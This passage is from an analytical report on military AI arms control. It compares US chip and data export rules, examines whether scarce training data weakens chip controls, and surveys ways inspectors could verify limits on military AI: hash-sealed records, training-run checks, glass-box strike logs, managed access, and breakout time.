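A useful comparison is the chip rule of 19 November 2026, which closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a threshold of 12 million in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. One Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them.

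| | Data rule, April 2025 | Chip rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Deals that give countries such as China and Russia access to Americans' bulk personal data or government-related data | Advanced chips for data centres that supply significant compute to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries |
| Where the limit lies | A number of people or devices over twelve months; no minimum for location data from the listed places | 12 million units of processing performance, added up across linked data centres |
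| Easiest way round it | Buying a copy from someone in a third country | Hiding who the customer is, or renting below the limit |
| Military AI it could slow | Software that tracks people or finds bases | Large general-purpose models |

Neither rule restricts labelled pictures of tanks. The chip rule also formally abolished a January 2025 American control on the parameters of some trained models, which the government had said it would not enforce. Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The government could not set such a deadline for data that a buyer has already copied.

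### Limits on sensors and collection

Countries could also agree to record less. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let members fly over one another's territory, allowed cameras to show details no smaller than about 30 centimetres. At that resolution, a tank seven metres long spans about 23 pixels. A person can notice a vehicle at that size but would find it hard to identify the type. Companies now sell satellite images of similar quality, so a country that accepted the same limit today could buy images it had promised not to collect.

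Governments can impose such limits on themselves, as with the 180-day limit on keeping intercepted drone signals. Any state could evade a broader agreement by fitting cameras for another purpose, such as navigation, and secretly keeping the recordings. Limits on collection would slow the development of almost every recognition model, including those that warn of incoming missiles. Rivals also need good sensors to watch each other's forces, so these limits could undermine other arms control agreements.

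### Whether scarce data weakens chip controls

If data is the bottleneck, chip controls may do little to slow military AI. The argument needs four premises:

1. Restricting an input slows an armed force only if more of that input would have improved its AI.
2. For much military AI, usable data runs out before compute does.
3. The models involved need few chips, so smugglers can supply them.
4. Chip rules leave data alone.

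A restriction matters today only if more of the restricted input would help, but it can matter later if that changes. The hypothetical team described earlier had enough images for five models and enough computing time for twenty. If export controls halved its computing time, it would still build five. If a war then gave it enough images for twenty models, it could build only ten. A chip rule can therefore limit how much a country gains from fixing its data.

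The premise that data runs out before compute is strong for weapons that recognise targets but weaker for general-purpose models, as the chip shortage on American spy agencies' networks shows. Chips can also replace some data. UNIDIR (2024), a study by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, discusses synthetic data alongside the data problems that hold back AI systems. If compute could produce good enough synthetic images, chip controls would make a data shortage harder to escape. The camouflage and vehicle tests give this argument only limited support, because their image models were already public and need only a few chips to run, and synthetic images worked much better when mixed with real ones.

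A rough calculation supports the claim that recognition models need few chips. Suppose a large detector performs 200 billion operations on each frame, and training takes three times as many. Training it on Ukraine's five million frames, with a hundred passes through the data, would take 3 × 10²⁰ operations. One H200, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could finish in three and a half days at full speed, or perhaps ten days in practice. The November rule's limit is about 760 such chips. Sastry and colleagues accept the general point, noting that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth as many as GPT-4. They add that specialised military AI probably needs approaches other than compute governance.

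Running a model can take more compute than training it. Ukraine's defence ministry analyses only some of its footage automatically because it lacks computing power. A force that wanted to search every drone feed in a large war would need many more chips to run its detection model than it used to train it.

Chip rules don't restrict data, but a government can restrict both chips and data. The more serious difficulty is that chip policy changes. In January 2026 the United States moved sales of H200-class chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review under strict conditions, according to Baker McKenzie. Ten months later it tightened controls on remote access to stop companies using data centres in other countries to get round existing restrictions, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)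 explains.

The argument holds for drones that find their own targets, but not for most intelligence analysis and staff work. Limits on large data centres would probably do little to slow Russian or Chinese drones.

### Whether scarce data gives negotiators time

Supporters of arms control could welcome a data bottleneck. On this view, a government can buy chips in one large order but has to build up a dataset gradually, with sensors, labellers and years of exercises that others can see. This would warn rivals and give diplomats time to agree on rules before the weapons worked well.

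Peacetime evidence supports the claim that data takes time to collect and label. ATRNet-STAR needed nearly two years, and the American labelling contract runs for up to seven. War can make the process much faster. Zvook, Ukraine's network of microphones, needs about a week to record a new type of drone, and engineers retrained Maven's models overnight in 2022. A force that prepares its storage, networks and labelling teams in peacetime could gather the data it had lacked for years in a few weeks of fighting. Outsiders would also have little warning, because they can't see a labelling team from space as they can a data centre.

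Negotiators are moving slowly. In November 2026, countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to continue, with 2028 as the target for rules, but made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons. Russian opposition weakened the result, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Still, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

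The UN also has a wider process on military AI, which began with a General Assembly resolution in December 2024. The process invited states and others to submit views by April 2025 for a report by the Secretary-General (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025). *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) reports that a new forum has since joined the process. UNIDIR (2026) lists "data practices" among the six priority themes that experts chose at a meeting in Bellagio, Italy, in 2024.

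These discussions mostly treat data as something to improve. *Bytes and Battles*, a paper by Afina and Grand-Clément on responsible military AI, raises the difficulty of finding or creating suitable training and test data as a concern. A cap on data would make that difficulty worse. An armed force might then field the same weapon with a less accurate model, which may be more likely to mistake a bus for a troop carrier. Restrictions on personal data, such as those Privacy International proposes, carry less of this risk because an army could still collect all the pictures of buses and troop carriers it needs.

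## Verifying limits on military AI when data is the scarce input

In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work, so neither has a stated way to check on the other. Such gaps are common, as Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight.

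*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks to past cooperation between the United States and China for ways to check shared commitments on AI safety. Most proposed methods rely on monitoring chips and data centres, which is a problem if data is the scarce input.

### What an inspector can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, treats checking them as straightforward because intelligence agencies probably know where they are.

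A recognition model leaves little for inspectors to see. Ukraine's labelled frames would fit on a portable drive, one chip could train a detector on them in days, and the finished model runs on a small board inside a drone. An inspector who opened the drone would find a camera, a battery and a computer whether a pilot or the software chose the targets. Reading the software would settle the question at the time, but Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible* that armed forces would consider such an inspection much too intrusive, and that a state could load a different version soon afterwards.

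Inspectors could use records to check how a state trained a model or used a weapon, provided that the state can't rewrite the records later.

### How a hash seals a record

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a second file that matches it.

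Suppose a state gives inspectors a hash of its training images in March. They learn nothing about the images from it, but if they get to see the data in September, they can hash it themselves. The two hashes will differ if the state has since deleted images it should not have used. A rival could work out the contents of a very short record by hashing every plausible version until one matched. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing prevents this.

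A hash shows only that a record has not changed since the state sealed it. The record may have been false or incomplete from the start.

### Checking how a state trained its models

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check large training runs. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the part of the model held in the chip's memory and logs a hash of that copy. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner for the training record that explains each hash.

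Shavit calculates that, for an owner of 100,000 chips, about 24,300 chip inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a training run the size of GPT-3's within a month. For a run thirty times larger, 771 inspections would be enough.

The detector trained on Ukraine's frames would need about a thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Chips in Shavit's example save a copy every ten days on average. If one chip trained the detector in three and a half days, the chance that it saved nothing would be about 70 percent. Even if training took ten days, that chance would be 37 percent, and if the chip did save a copy, inspectors would still have to pick that chip out of 100,000. Shavit acknowledges that the plan doesn't cover small-scale training and could miss harms such as vision models for terrorists' drones.

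Inspectors also need to tell a true training record from a forged one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, start by tying the training run to its data. The trainer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes to a random number r, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The number s determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which training goes through the data. Changing one picture changes the whole order, so it is very hard to train on one dataset and later invent an innocent one that leads to the same model.

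A model does slightly better on examples it has just seen, so the inspectors then check whether each saved version shows this effect most strongly for the data that the trainer claims to have used just before saving it. Testing 1 percent of the data this way adds about 1.3 percent to the training compute. If part of the run looks suspicious, the inspectors can repeat that part and compare the results.

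In one experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a small language model and secretly added text to one of the run's eighteen segments. The memory test did not detect the addition, but the model's parameters had moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating the segment revealed the added text. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data added to a few segments would go undetected.

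This loophole matters a great deal for recognition models. The TNO detector needed only 360 labelled photographs, which would be 0.007 percent of a dataset the size of Ukraine's. Pictures that rare would teach a model little if the trainer mixed them in with the rest, but a state could use them in a short extra round of training after the inspectors left. The tests might also need changes for image models, because these often train on a smaller dataset many times over.

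### Layers built around large data centres

Inspectors have to check that a state's declared AI work follows the rules and that the state does no undeclared AI work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, combined in case one fails: security features inside chips, devices that tap the links between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

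Their scheme covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Even a thousand chips running for two months is 60,000 chip-days, and the detector needs about ten chip-days. They consider limits on military models, which could take the form of restrictions on weapons data, but note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow uses. They say their methods could check a rule about 90 percent of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it.

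Inspectors would also need to know where the data came from. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing a random sample back to a public dataset or an outside supplier. That could work for a chatbot's training text, but an air force's images come from its own secret flights, so no independent party can vouch for them.

Data labellers might be a better source of evidence than chips. Maven had 400 labellers at one point. Baker and colleagues' list of employees who might notice a violation includes engineers, officials and data centre staff but leaves out labellers. A labeller could report that a banned dataset exists. But someone who draws boxes round trucks can't tell whether the model will be used to warn a convoy or guide a missile, so labellers would be little help in enforcing a rule about how a state uses its models.

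Newer proposals still mostly concern data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a fingerprint of all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but does not offer a way to judge whether the work inside is allowed. Someone could also carry a dataset in on a drive, so inspectors would have to control physical access too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews designs for a tamper-proof processor that would sit beside an AI chip and log hashes of its training data.

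*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that produces signed records of training runs for small models that work on images or tables, which are closer in scale to a drone's recognition model. It covers only training that an engineer chooses to run on it, so it suits a supplier who wants to prove good conduct to a customer but would not stop a state that wanted to cheat.

### One drone strike under seal

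Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, avoid the problem of training data by checking what happened in each attack. Their proposed treaty would require a person to choose every target and order every attack, with narrow exceptions for defences against incoming missiles and shells. For one strike on a truck, the checks would work like this:

1. The pilot selects the truck at 14:32:05 and orders the attack at 14:32:11. The control station stores what was on the pilot's screen, a video that includes the pilot's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the pilot and the responsible commander.
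2. A recorder at the station hashes this record and stores the hash with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because its design would be public.
3. The station sends the hash and the time to another glass box on the drone.
4. The drone fires at 14:32:12, and its glass box logs the time and a hash of the drone's own data.
5. The state keeps the full records. An international treaty body collects only the hashes and times, during inspections or over a secure link.

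The station's hash on the drone shows that the two were in contact, and the order's timestamp must be earlier than the shot's. Later the treaty body can ask for the full record and check it against the hash. Altmann suggests waiting until the record no longer matters to the fighting, probably some months and not much more than a year. The treaty body could pick strikes at random or challenge suspicious ones, such as those where a drone reacted too fast for a person to be in control or a swarm split into more groups than its operators could steer.

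Random checks don't have to cover many strikes. If a state could not produce a valid record for 1 percent of its strikes, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those strikes about 95 percent of the time, even if the state had carried out millions.

A state has several ways to cheat:

- It could use weapons that it never registered, so that no glass box records the attack. Inspectors would have to learn of the strike from wreckage, witnesses or video.
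- It could feed false video to the control station. The hash would then faithfully seal a fake.
- It could have a pilot approve whatever the software proposes. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to judge each target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a video of someone's hands can't show what that person was thinking.
- It could refuse to hand over a record or say that it was lost. Altmann concedes that nobody knows whether states would release the originals, and that researchers have yet to study cheating systematically.

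Drones that destroy themselves in the attack need a different procedure. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station beforehand and that the station compute both hashes. But in Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, so the record would show the pilot choosing a tank but not whether the drone then switched to another target.

### What the data gives away

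Military data is especially hard to inspect because it reveals so much. Training frames show how sharp a state's cameras are, where its drones fly and which vehicles it wants to find. A rival that learned the dataset had no pictures of its newest tank would know that the tank was relatively safe for now. An inspector who copied the data would also acquire the scarce input itself.

Nuclear and chemical inspectors handle secrets through managed access, in which the host lets them in but may hide what they don't need to see. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads, and argue that AI has no equivalent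 test because researchers can't yet examine a model and agree on what harm it might do.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The host may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers. Chemical inspectors can often manage without the computers, because a sample can show whether a banned chemical was present. Inspecting a dataset under the same rules would be harder, because nearly all the evidence is on the computers. These inspections are untested even for chemical weapons, since no member state has ever demanded one.

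Shavit proposes a small computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The state loads its data, the cluster confirms that the hashes match, and an agreed program checks the data and reports only the result. If a treaty banned training weapons to target people, the program could look for people among the labelled targets and print "pass" or "fail". A state could get round a simple version by labelling people as "vehicle type 9", so the program would also need an image-recognition model to check the pictures. A series of yes-or-no answers can still reveal a lot, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance.

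Site owners may also distrust the inspectors' devices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reads its devices' logs on site while the owner watches. Baker and colleagues suggest copying this practice and letting the owner check a random sample of the devices for hidden functions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspections of military production sites would take two to four years to set up, and lists lack of political will and loss of privacy as the likely obstacles.

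### Records that engineers and inspectors both need

All these methods require a state to keep its data. Choi and colleagues' method needs the complete dataset, in order, and saved versions of the model. The treaty body needs the original strike record months after the event. An armed force that overwrites its recordings or loses track of which frames trained which model would fail a fair inspection, and inspectors could not easily tell carelessness from cheating.

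Deletion rules could have the same effect. The American 180-day limit on keeping intercepted drone signals doesn't apply to strike records, but under a similar limit the military would have to delete many of those records before the treaty body asked for them.

Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. Suppose each strike record holds two minutes of video from two cameras at 5 megabits a second, or 150 megabytes. Ukraine says it hits more than 6,600 targets a day, which would produce about one terabyte of records daily. A year of records would equal about two and a half days of raw sensor data from one American warship. Even if each hit took ten attacks, the total would be less than a month of the ship's data. Altmann says armed forces already record remote attacks routinely, so the main additions would be the glass boxes and a way to collect the hashes.

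The same archive is excellent training data because each record pairs a video with the target a trained pilot chose, which can serve as a label. A treaty that required every force to keep such records would therefore help each of them build a model that chooses targets without a pilot.

### How fast a state could break out

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb after deciding to break its limits. For a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, the equivalent is the time from that decision to a working weapon, which depends heavily on what the state has stored.

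| What the state already has | What it still has to do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Drones whose software can already choose targets | Change a setting | Almost none |
| Five million labelled frames | Train a model and fit it to its drones | Days to train, then weeks to fit each design |
| Five million frames without labels | Label them first | About 26 more working days for 400 people |
| No recordings | Collect and label examples | A week for Zvook's microphones in wartime, nearly two years for ATRNet-STAR |

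The labelling estimate assumes one minute per frame and an eight-hour day. A state in a hurry could label a varied sample of 100,000 frames in about half a day if it accepted a weaker model.

Gubrud and Altmann recognised in 2013 that switching a remotely controlled weapon to full autonomy might take only a software change. They expected testing to give inspectors more warning, because powerful autonomous weapons would need long trials that a state would struggle to hide. That is plausible for a state that wants reliable weapons in peacetime. In a war, inspectors might get no such warning, since Maven's managers sent barely tested models to real conflicts. A state could also disguise trials as exercises with a pilot in charge.

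Making states delete their footage would lengthen breakout time, but it would also destroy the evidence that inspectors need. One compromise would be to encrypt the strike records and split the key between the state and the treaty body, so that neither could open them alone. The state could not train a model on the sealed copies, but it could still train on any unencrypted recordings that its units kept for their own use, and inspectors would have no reliable way to find those.
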